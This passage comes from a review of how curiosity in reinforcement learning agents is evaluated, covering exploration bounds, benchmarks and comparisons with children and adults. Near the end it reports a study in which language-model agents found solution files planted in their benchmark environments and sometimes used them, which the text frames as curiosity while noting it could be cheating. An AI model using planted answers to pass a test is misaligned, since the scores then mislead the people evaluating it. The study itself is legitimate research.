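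The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the state of the boxes and on whether the agent had just eaten, but not on the agent's location. In one version of the experiment, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, lives lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half. The table compares the best reward function they found with the best one that rewarded only eating.

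| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: eating only | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
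| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both versions, the agent with the best reward ate more over its life than the agent rewarded only for eating. Under the best reward, the agent scores higher for opening a box even when it gets no meal from it. When food was available throughout, opening a box earned 0.1 or 0.2. When there was no food in the first half, opening a box reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01. That was enough to make the agent play with the boxes for 10,000 steps, so it already knew how to open them when food appeared.

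The agent with the best reward also ran back and forth between the boxes. The walk took fewer than ten steps on average, and an open box took ten steps on average to close, so going back and forth usually brought more meals than waiting. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

Some other rewards made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat. If the researchers had counted opened boxes, they would have ranked these agents first.

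The second experiment used a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent couldn't see it without going there. The agent planned ahead with a learned model, but the model assumed that what the agent could currently observe was all that mattered. After a meal, it therefore predicted another worm in places where the agent had found one before. The candidate rewards had two parts:

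$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\,\phi_c$$

φ_F is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. φ_c lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the longer it has been since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The two β's are weights.

When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck in most of the 200 sampled environments and ate less than an agent that moved at random. The best reward put a relatively large weight on φ_c, and with it the agent ate several orders of magnitude more worms than with the reward for eating alone. Its model was still wrong about the worms, but the second part of the reward kept it searching the corridors systematically. This agent needed to explore all its life, so a curiosity bonus that faded with training would eventually have become too small to keep it exploring.

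Both experiments support the claim that a reward for exploring can serve an end the agent isn't directly pursuing. They test readiness more narrowly than the framework allows, because the end was always eating. Only the food's location varied, as if people always asked the robot for the same parcel but kept moving it. The researchers also chose which features the rewards could use, and in the second experiment they chose φ_c because they expected it to help.

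A designer can use the framework to select a form of curiosity once F and the environments are chosen, but not to choose them. For the boxes, the search selected a reward for opening things, which would be useless in the corridors. For a household robot, someone has to specify the households and the jobs.

### Readiness for every possible task

A designer who doesn't know the task distribution could require good performance at every task. The lowest success rate across tasks is a poor way to measure this, because if one room is bricked up, every robot scores 0 at reaching it and they all tie. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best possible policy for each task.

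In their set-up, the agent first explores for K episodes of H steps each and receives no reward. It then has to stop. Someone gives it a reward function r, which pays between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent must work out a policy π̂ from its records alone. An adversary may choose r to exploit gaps in those records. The exploration has succeeded if, with high probability,

$$V^*(r) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(r) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } r$$

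V*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve in an episode, V^π̂(r) is the expected total reward of the agent's own policy, and ε is the largest shortfall the designer will accept. With episodes of 10 steps and ε = 0.5, the agent's expected total may fall short of the best by up to half a point out of a possible ten, whatever the task.

A better explorer meets this standard in fewer episodes. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs at most the first number of episodes below, and that no algorithm can always manage with fewer than the second:

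$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{H^2 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of states therefore quadruples the exploration required, and so does halving ε.

Their algorithm ignores any state that is too hard to reach. If even the best policy reaches a cupboard only once in a million episodes, a reward for being there hardly changes any policy's expected reward. For every other state, the algorithm sets a temporary reward for being there and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find policies that reach it. It then runs policies chosen at random from this collection, records what happens, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting.

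By this standard of coverage, the agent should visit each state roughly in proportion to how often the best policy could reach it, rather than visiting all states equally often. If a state is reachable in only 1 per cent of episodes, the agent doesn't need to visit it as often as the entrance hall.

An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes, so preparing for every possible reward adds a factor of S. The agent with a known reward can concentrate on the differences between actions that affect that reward. To be ready for any reward, an agent has to learn how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state, and there are S²A such probabilities. In the proof of the lower bound, many actions lead to a large number of end points with almost equal probability. Rewards can be placed on those end points so that even small errors in the agent's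 estimates make it choose the wrong action.

The agent needs less exploration if it has to be ready for only some tasks. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can prepare for N tasks in about log(N)·H⁵SA/ε² episodes, so going from 10 tasks to 1,000 only triples the number of episodes. Their agent receives sample rewards for the steps it has recorded, but not the reward function itself. It therefore has to estimate the rewards as well as the environment, and no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

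Later papers reduced the dependence on H. For environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step, the leading terms are now:

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One reward that it knows from the start | H³SA/ε² |
| A limited set of rewards that it learns afterwards | H³SA/ε² |
| Every possible reward | H³S²A/ε² |

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the result for a limited set of tasks, and notes that essentially no algorithm could do better even if it knew the reward in advance. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that the extra factor of S in the last row is unavoidable. In an environment with 100 states, an agent that must be ready for any task needs about 100 times as much exploration as one that must be ready only for a limited set.

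That comparison holds only when the designer requires high accuracy. According to *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best earlier bound for a limited set also includes a start-up term of about S²AH⁴/ε. With 100 states and 10 steps, this term is the larger of the two unless ε is below 0.001.

Grading by the worst case means the designer doesn't have to assign probabilities to tasks, but it doesn't make the grade neutral. An adversary can attach a reward to any state, including one that differs from its neighbour only by a digit on a screen, so the agent must learn how the digits change as thoroughly as it learns how the door works. Someone who thinks nobody will ever care about the digits has a reason to reject this standard. The results also assume a table of states and a fresh start after every episode, so they don't apply directly to a robot that sees through a camera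 and can fall down the stairs.

### What skills can prepare an agent for

An agent can practise a repertoire of *skills*, policies learned without external reward, instead of keeping records for later. One common method gives each skill a label z and trains the agent so that an observer could identify the skill from the states the agent visits. Formally, the agent maximises the mutual information I(s; z) between states and labels. This resembles empowerment, with whole policies in place of single actions.

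Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a repertoire prepares an agent for every task. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, and show that every skill the method finds is the best policy for some reward. But with S states and A actions, the method normally finds at most S different skills, while up to A^S different policies can each be best for some reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 policies. An agent that only picks the best skill from its repertoire will therefore do worse than it could on many tasks, and longer training won't help.

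The repertoire is still useful as a starting point. Suppose the agent begins with a distribution ρ over states, and an adversary then chooses the reward r. The agent adapts by moving to a new distribution ρ*, and pays both for the reward it still misses and for the distance it has moved. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that

$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Big(\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big)=\max_{p(z)} I(s;z)$$

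where ρ⁺ is the best distribution for the reward and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The starting point with the lowest worst-case cost is the average of the skills, each weighted by its probability p(z).

For example, suppose an agent can go instantly to any of three rooms and stay there. It has three skills, one for staying in each room. If it starts from their average, a third of its time in each room, every skill is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, away. If it started with 80 per cent of its time in the first room and 10 per cent in each of the others, the other two skills would be 3.32 bits away, so the worst-case distance would more than double.

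The comparison changes again when the odds of each task are known. If 80 per cent of tasks require staying in the first room and 10 per cent require staying in each of the other two, the lopsided start has an average distance of 0.92 bits, while the even start still has 1.58. Eysenbach and colleagues note the same contrast with *meta-learning*, in which an agent trains on sample tasks to learn similar ones quickly. Meta-learning methods usually aim for good average performance on a known distribution of tasks, whereas this theorem concerns the worst case.

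The theorem also assumes that the agent adapts by moving directly from one distribution over states to another, without having to discover which actions would produce the new one. The researchers call this model "somewhat unrealistic and idealized", so a real agent might do better with a different starting point.

### From URLB to larger tests

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) built a standard benchmark for readiness in *URLB*. Agents explored for up to 2 million steps without a task, then had 100,000 steps to learn one. The twelve tasks were split equally among a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The researchers divided each score by that of an agent trained on the task for 2 million steps. The best of eight exploration methods reached only 40 to 70 per cent of that agent's score. No method was best both when agents sensed their exact positions and when they saw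 images. In half of 18 comparisons, exploring for longer didn't improve later results or made them worse.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance from images. It also found that an agent's estimates of future intrinsic reward did not transfer easily to new tasks, which suggests keeping what the agent learned about its environment but replacing those estimates.

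Keller and colleagues did this in a much larger comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards. They hold that the purpose of exploration is to build a world model that helps with later tasks, and they used those tasks to grade exploration. Nine of the rewards were based on prediction, four on rarely visited states and eleven on control. Each reward could affect the world model only through the experience the agent collected.

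They combined every reward with three kinds of world model, making 72 combinations. All three models predict how an internal summary of the situation will change, but they learn the summary differently:

- DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct what the agent currently observes.
- NE-Dreamer learns to predict a compressed version of the next observation.
- R2-Dreamer learns to match a compressed version of the current observation.

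In the *zero-shot* tests, the agent practised the task only in imagination, on sequences of events that its world model generated. A separate predictor had learned the task's rewards from the exploration data, but it did not influence the exploration or the world model. In the *few-shot* tests, the researchers kept the world model and the stored experience but discarded what the agent had learned about how to act and what reward to expect. The replacements trained briefly in imagination, and then the agent practised the real task for a limited number of steps.

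On 25 simulated control tasks in which the agent sensed its own joints, many of the rewards led to zero-shot scores as high as those of agents trained on the task. Craftax, a survival game, was much harder. The agent scores points for achievements such as waking up or making a stone pickaxe, many of which depend on earlier ones. After 5 million steps of exploration, the best zero-shot agent reached 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the game.

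In Craftax, the best few-shot agent scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9. The best agent combined DreamerV3 with a reward called Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies a state's novelty relative to the recent past by its novelty relative to everything the agent has ever seen. Keller and colleagues suggest that the longer memory helps in a game where progress depends on long chains of achievements. This combination was the best of 72, so luck may have raised its score somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

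An agent starting from scratch would need about 3.1 million steps to score 15.8, or 6.2 times as much practice. But this comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. Counting everything, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps to reach a score that ordinary training reaches in 3.1 million, so exploring first was a bad bargain if Craftax was the only task that mattered. It saved about 2.6 million steps of practice. Two tasks with savings of that size would just repay the exploration, and every further task would be a gain. The value of curiosity here therefore depends on how many tasks come later as well as on which ones. (These figures are approximate, because the researchers measured the score and the equivalent practice in slightly different ways.)

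The transfer tests also gave mixed results. Agents explored with a simulated walker in an environment built for standing, then had to stand, walk and run without further practice. Prediction-based rewards gave the best results overall, while rewards for control did badly when the agent saw images. In a simulated kitchen, agents trained with RND, a prediction-based reward, opened a microwave every time. No intrinsic reward produced any success with a hinged cabinet, and only one did with a burner, 20 per cent of the time. An average over all the kitchen tasks would hide that the same agent could succeed every time at one task and never at another.

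### No single best reward

Keller and colleagues found that rewards based on prediction were the strongest family overall, but no single reward was best across environments, senses and world models. When the walker sensed its joints, R2-Dreamer gave the best results in the few-shot tests. Combining it with ICM saved the most practice, while combining it with RND gave the highest score after a fixed amount of practice.

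The researchers also averaged each reward's few-shot improvement over training from scratch. These are some of the averages, in percentage points of the score of an agent trained on the task:

| Intrinsic reward | What it rewards | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | States far from those already visited | 25.8 |
| NGU | Short-term and long-term novelty combined | 23.8 |
| RND | Error in predicting a fixed random network | 20.1 |
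| Disagreement | Differences between several models' predictions | 19.8 |
| Vanilla Curiosity | Error in predicting the world model's own summary | 17.7 |
| ICM | Error in predicting features that reveal the last action | 12.8 |
| APT variant | States far from those already visited | −1.7 |

Proto-RL is ahead of NGU here, although NGU had the best result in Craftax. The average covers six walker tests and three Craftax settings, and someone who cared only about games like Craftax would have no reason to use those weights. The 2-point difference is also too small to settle much. Two rewards for reaching rarely visited states finished at opposite ends of the table.

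Even the ranking of families depends on similar choices. The researchers ranked all 24 rewards in six settings and took the four highest-ranked members of each family, using the world model that suited that family best. On a scale from 0 to 100, the prediction family scored 83, the family for rarely visited states 65, and the control family 53. Four of the six settings involved the walker. The prediction family's best four were also chosen from nine members, while the family for rarely visited states had only four. Family size can't fully explain the ranking, since the control family had eleven members and came last.

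Finally, the verdict depends on whether an agent must perform at once or has time to learn. Keller and colleagues varied how long the agents practised in imagination before trying the real task. For the walker, more imagined practice improved both the zero-shot score and later learning. In Craftax, it improved the zero-shot score up to a point but made the agents worse at learning from real experience. The researchers suspect that the world model was accurate about familiar situations but inaccurate about those needed for further progress, so the agents settled on plans that worked only in the familiar part of the game.

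### Who may set the distribution

If a result depends on the task distribution, the agent being tested should not choose that distribution. Robot B would put all the probability on the workshop and score 0.95, and a robot that had learned only to stand still would choose standing still as its task. Letting the agent choose would be the same mistake as grading it by its own intrinsic reward.

A researcher who has already seen the results can similarly influence the ranking. With the two robots, the researcher can pick the winner by setting the workshop's probability above or below 0.46. The researcher should therefore fix the distribution before the agents explore. Publishing the score for every task also helps, because readers can then apply their own probabilities and see how much these would have to change to alter the ranking.

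Equal weights are less impartial than they look, because they depend on how the designers divided up the tasks. In URLB, a third of the tasks consist of reaching for one of four positions with an arm. If the designers had added four more positions, arm tasks would have made up half of the benchmark, even if no one had argued that arms had become more important.

The people who will use the agent have the best claim to set the distribution, since they suffer the consequences when it fails. They can estimate the probabilities from the jobs they have needed in the past, or use a range if they are unsure. Suppose a manager believes only that between 30 and 70 per cent of jobs will be in the workshop. Robot B's average then lies between 0.50 and 0.76, while A's stays at 0.60. A cautious manager would choose A because B's average could be as low as 0.50. Using a range lets the manager be cautious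 without having to prepare for every task that an adversary could invent.

When people know the exact tasks and there are only a few, they should train the agent on them directly, without using curiosity. More often they know the kind of job but not the details, as in the experiment with the boxes, where every agent had to find food but each had to learn a different route. Exploration also lets an agent learn something once and use it in many tasks.

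Users may also care about what happens before the first task. Laskin and colleagues warn that robots exploring without a task may behave in ways their designers didn't intend, and may damage themselves or their surroundings. A grade for the evening's job, like coverage, doesn't reflect such damage unless the users include it in the score.

A harder problem is that people can assign probabilities only to tasks they have thought of. Suppose a robot wanders into the basement and discovers a gas leak. If nobody had put "check for gas" on the list of tasks, the discovery would add nothing to its score, and a robot that spent the same hour learning where the parcels are kept would rank higher. The users would still be glad of the discovery, and would probably add gas leaks to the list.

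## Judging curiosity by behaviour and likeness to people

A person in the same basement would probably smell the gas and look for its source, even though nobody had put gas leaks on a list. Because people explore well in situations that no one planned for, researchers have used them as a model for curious machines. By one definition, an agent succeeds if it explores as people do. By another, it succeeds if it behaves in ways that people recognise as curious, such as seeking the answer to a question and stopping once it finds it. Neither definition needs a task distribution, but an agent's resemblance to a curious person may not reflect how much it learns.

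### Frames that people also saw

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, made an early attempt to measure agents' likeness to people. They ran seven agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five of the seven on a wood-collecting task in Minecraft, which gave 26 pairs of agent and environment. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one maximised the score. The other four used RND or ICM, the two prediction-error rewards from the Atari comparisons, either alone or together with the score. Agents played 100 million frames of each Atari game and 12 million of Minecraft.

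The researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four shades of grey, so that nearly identical images counted as one. If A is the set of different images an agent saw and H the set that people saw in recorded games, the agent's human similarity is

$$S = \frac{|A \cap H|}{|A \cup H|}$$

Human similarity is 0 if the agent and the people saw no images in common, and 1 if they saw exactly the same ones. The researchers calculated input entropy (the evenness measure H, applied to images), information gain and empowerment from each agent's recorded play. They then correlated these with the task reward and with human similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

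| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All three measures of exploration correlated more strongly with human similarity than with task reward. In Seaquest, the agent trained on the score earned about five times as much per step as the random agent but overlapped with people half as much. Matusch and colleagues conclude that designers who want human-like behaviour should prefer intrinsic objectives to typical task rewards.

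However, frame overlap tends to favour agents that see more. Suppose a person saw 1,000 different images. A cautious agent sees 100 images, 50 of which the person also saw, so it scores 50/1,050, or 4.8 per cent. A roaming agent sees 2,000 images, 400 of which the person also saw, so it scores 400/2,600, or 15.4 per cent. The roaming agent's score is about three times as high, although the person saw only 20 per cent of its images, compared with 50 per cent of the cautious agent's. Input entropy also tends to rise with the number of different images, so part of its correlation with frame overlap comes from how the two are calculated. The bias reverses when an agent sees far more than the person did. An agent that saw all of the person's images and 99,000 others would score only 1 per cent.

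Matusch and colleagues also measured likeness with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares distributions instead of counting shared images. The correlation with human similarity fell to 0.77 for input entropy and 0.67 for information gain, and stayed at 0.66 for empowerment, so the relationship doesn't depend entirely on counting images.

The agent that did nothing is a bigger problem. It saw very little, so it came last on almost every measure, and one such outlier can create a strong correlation by itself. Removing it from the published values lowers the correlation between input entropy and human similarity from 0.83 to 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge, from 0.89 to 0.62 in Seaquest, and from 0.96 to 0.80 in Breakout. These numbers are rough because they come from six agents per game. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the correlation shows little more than that people and active agents both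 see more than an agent that stands still.

It is also unclear what kind of human behaviour the agents resembled. The recordings had only about 250,000 frames for each Atari game, and Matusch and colleagues don't know what instructions the players had received. If the players were trying to win, high similarity would mean an agent saw what competitive players see, which may differ from what curious players see.

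### Children in a maze

A researcher can avoid this last problem by asking people to explore freely. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) gave children aged four and five a controller with the same four actions an agent would have in DeepMind Lab, a simulated three-dimensional world. The children first explored a maze with no goal. They then searched a maze with the same layout for a "gummy", and searched again with the most direct route blocked. The researchers sorted the children into three groups by how much of the maze they covered in the first part.

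| Group | Share of maze explored freely | Average steps to find the gummy |
|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | 71% | 66 |

Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the high explorers had built a more complete mental map. But children who are good with the controller might both explore more and find things faster, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A map should help most when the usual route is closed, yet in the blocked maze the researchers found no link between earlier exploration and the number of steps, which counts somewhat against the map explanation.

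They also compared the children with depth-first search, a simple procedure that follows a path to its end and then returns to the most recent branch it hasn't tried. At junctions and dead ends, the children's choices matched this procedure 89.6 per cent of the time when exploring freely and 96.0 per cent when looking for the gummy. A program that follows the procedure exactly would therefore look much like a child in this maze, even though it has no world model or intrinsic reward and would search the same way in a maze it had already searched a hundred times.

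In a second experiment, with children aged four to six, a trail of apples led some of them to the goal. The researchers expected these children to explore less and to do worse when the route was later blocked. Early data suggested that they explored less but did no worse once the route was blocked. All these results were preliminary, and the researchers had not yet trained any reinforcement learning agent in the mazes, so their claims about how children and agents differ are predictions.

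*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) studied cause and effect instead of mazes. Young children experimented with objects and were then asked which ones were "blickets", a made-up name for objects with a hidden power. This task lets researchers check what the children learned as well as how they behaved. The paper compares the children only with simple optimal models, and does not establish what reward would make an agent explore as children do.

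### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

The fullest comparison so far uses Crafter, the survival game in which Keller and colleagues tested readiness for later tasks. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 26 children (average age nine) and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did, but were not told of any goal and saw no score. The researchers also trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, and each agent played for a million steps. The first kind used NovelD, an intrinsic reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. The second used APT, an intrinsic reward for reaching states far from those already visited. The third received a hand-made reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements. A fourth, untrained kind acted at random.

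Adults beat the intrinsically motivated agents on all five of the researchers' scores, and beat the children on all but breadth. The scores covered the number, breadth and depth of achievements and the share of the map visited. Agents needed over 100 times as many interactions with the game to perform about as well as people. Some of this gap reflects what people already knew. The agents had to discover even that trees give wood, while 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles.

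The agent with the hand-made reward wasn't curious, but it came closest to adults in the average number of achievements per game. Judged by that result alone, it would be the most human-like agent.

Lidayan and colleagues then found that two intrinsic objectives, entropy and empowerment, were associated with successful exploration in both children and adults, but information gain wasn't. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so the researchers suggest that variety (entropy) may be the better guide early on and control (empowerment) later.

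The way the researchers defined states probably helped to produce this result. A state consisted of what the player was facing and carrying, and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. Making a pickaxe counts as an achievement, and it also creates new states by adding an item to the player's inventory. More states tend to mean more entropy, and also more empowerment, because the researchers added empowerment up over all states. Information gain, by contrast, was based on log(1 + N), where N is how often a player had tried an action in a state, so the first attempt at any action added the same amount whether or not it had an effect. The researchers point out that a player can gain a lot of "information" by trying useless actions.

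An earlier version of the study, published in 2023 as *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration*, found a positive correlation for information gain as well. Neither result shows which objective people pursue, because there were so few players and the measures depend so much on their definitions.

The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as needing to find meat, unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Achievements had no such relationship with the share of questions, which might seem the clearest sign of curiosity. This was an exploratory analysis of a very small group.

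"Exploring as people do" also depends on which people one means. Giron and Wu (2023), in *Do humans and algorithms learn alike*, describe children's behaviour as often random and adults' as more goal-directed. Kosoy and colleagues prefer children as a model because children learn so much with little instruction, but a designer who wanted the best performance in Crafter would copy the adults.

### Matching people's efficiency

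ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games in which the agent has to discover what counts as winning, also compares agents with people, but only by how many actions they need. It doesn't measure whether they see the same things or make the same choices.

The human benchmark was originally the second-best person on each level, so the test demanded more than ordinary human play. The scoring rule squares the ratio of the benchmark's actions to the player's, so a typical player who needed twice as many actions would score only 25 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that in at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could work out the best path. The wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions, so the second-best player may simply have guessed right. ARC Prize revised its scoring after studying nearly a million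 scorecards from the public games.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in one harness shows that the best agents have since caught up with people on this measure. ARC Prize found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, the number of actions it takes to finish a level is generally within the human range. The organisation had expected even successful systems to need far more actions than people.

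Two players can take a similar number of actions but explore in different ways. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100 per cent on the public games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can have a program written that simulates the game, try to prove that program wrong, and use it to plan. Another system, Retrodict, logs every frame and acts on a theory only once the theory accounts for everything recorded so far. Few people play like this. A person who wants to know what a button does will usually press it, because that is easier than analysing fifty earlier frames. The score counts actions but not thought, so it favours systems that think a great deal before they act.

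### Five properties of specific curiosity

Instead of comparing agents with records of human play, a researcher can ask what makes behaviour look curious in the first place. Ady and colleagues drew five properties from research on specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information:

- *Directedness towards inostensible referents.* An "inostensible referent" is the unknown thing that a question is about. A curious learner makes for the place where the answer is likely to be. In one experiment they cite, more people took the stairs when a sign by the lift asked a trivia question and said that the answer was in the stairwell.
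- *Cessation when satisfied.* The search ends with the answer. A reader who has learned how the hero escaped doesn't keep rereading that page.
- *Voluntary exposure.* People seek out situations that will make them curious, although unanswered questions can be frustrating. They buy mystery novels, for example.
- *Transience.* Curiosity ends when something else takes the learner's attention. A shopper who longs to read about a film star's family troubles at the checkout has forgotten them by the time he or she is outside.
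- *Coherent long-term learning.* Curiosity favours questions that connect with what the learner already knows. A birdwatcher hears an unfamiliar song and wants to identify it, while a companion with no interest in birds hardly notices.

The first two properties set specific curiosity apart from most intrinsic rewards. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a picture of a mug whose writing is partly hidden. A curious reader turns the page, where a second picture shows the mug from another angle. An intrinsic reward for seeing the first picture would encourage an agent to return to it, even though it doesn't show the rest of the writing.

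An observer still needs to know what question the person is trying to answer. Someone who steps on the same floorboard four times may be checking whether it causes a strange noise, which takes several trials. If the person already knew the answer, the same behaviour would break the rule about stopping.

### Removing the properties one at a time

Ady and colleagues built three of the properties (directedness, cessation and voluntary exposure) into a simple agent. In a grid of 11 by 11 cells, the agent could stay put or move sideways, up or diagonally up. If it moved off the top, it reappeared in the middle of the bottom row. The central cell represented a bookshop. Whenever the agent entered that cell, a target representing the page that answers a new question appeared at random in one of nine cells near the top.

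The agent kept two sets of values for the cells. The temporary values, V_c, were 0 at the target and more negative further away, and they led the agent straight there. When it arrived, it erased them. The lasting values, V, guided it the rest of the time. After each move from cell x to cell x′, the agent adjusted V(x) by a small fraction of

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - \left[V(x) + V_c(x)\right]$$

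R was always 0 because the grid contained no rewards. Subtracting a negative V_c raises the lasting value of the cells the agent crosses while it is curious. The rise is largest at the start of the search, furthest from the target, and zero at the target. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the agent learned to return to the bookshop but not to the old targets.

The researchers then removed each property in turn:

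- Without directedness, the agent got stuck in arbitrary loops. It reached 1.2 targets per trial on average, and none at all in nearly half of the trials.
- Without cessation, it went straight to its first target and stayed there for the rest of the trial, making 4,996 further visits.
- Without voluntary exposure, it still went straight to each target, but found its way back to the bookshop only by chance. It reached 54.2 targets on average, far fewer than the complete agent.

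The first two results follow almost directly from the design, because an agent with no rule for stopping will not stop. Voluntary exposure is more interesting because the agent had to learn it and could fail to. The grid was 101 cells wide and had no fixed point of return, so the agent could get stuck among cells it had once crossed on the way to a target. In one trial it visited the bookshop only twice.

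The researchers, not the agent, decided which cell would make it curious and where the "answer" would be, and they gave it a perfect map. The agent behaved in three recognisably curious ways but learned only a route to the bookshop, because the target held no information. Ady and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave the hard part, recognising what one doesn't know, to later work. The experiment shows that the properties can work together in a machine, but also that an agent can have them and fail by every standard based on knowledge.

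### Finding an answer and ignoring it

Agents built on language models can show the opposite fault, in which valuable information is in front of the agent and it does nothing about it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* defines "environmental curiosity" as the ability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. The planted solutions mentioned earlier were a test of this ability, in three existing sets of tasks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (repairs to software), the researchers left a file called "solution" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld (everyday jobs such as managing email), they added a command whose documentation said that it returned the complete solution. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent saw the file or command, and the percentage in which it opened, ran or called it:

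| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-Bench: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100.0 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

In AppWorld, the agents almost never used a solution they had seen. They did so much more often in Terminal-Bench, where GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning used the solution in about 63 per cent of the runs in which they saw it. The paper's general conclusion that agents ignore most of the solutions they find is therefore too strong for those two models on that benchmark.

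An agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, since it could be a trap, or using it could be cheating. The researchers had GLM-4.7 read what it and gpt-oss-120b had written after seeing a solution they didn't use. GLM-4.7 was partly judging itself, but the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found the evidence it gave correct. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 4.9 per cent of cases the agent said it preferred its own approach. Usually the agents didn't mention the solution at all, or listed it among other items and moved on. When the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, it used the solution in 53.3 per cent of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 37.1 per cent without the interruption, so it could evidently use the information but often needed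 a prompt to consider it.

More reasoning also helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11.1 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.1 per cent at its highest. Telling the agent to investigate every file it found raised the figure from 23.1 to 37.1 per cent. The same instruction raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0 to 44.5 per cent, so it helped even when there was no shortcut to find.

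In one set-up tested on SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file-editing tool raised the share of tasks gpt-oss-120b completed from 46.9 to 50.9 per cent, but lowered the share of runs in which it used the planted solution from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent. Anyone measuring only task success would have concluded that the agent had improved, and missed that it was paying less attention to its surroundings.

This is a better test of curiosity than resemblance to human play in one respect, because the researchers know that the overlooked information mattered. It is also narrow, because the agents were working on assigned tasks, and someone with a job to do may sensibly ignore most of what is around them. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also compared models only with one another, so we can't tell from the study how often a busy programmer would open the file.

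### Whether people are the right model

Human curiosity serves people, who have one body, limited attention and fairly short lives. A critic can therefore object that a machine that copies human curiosity will copy solutions to problems it doesn't have.

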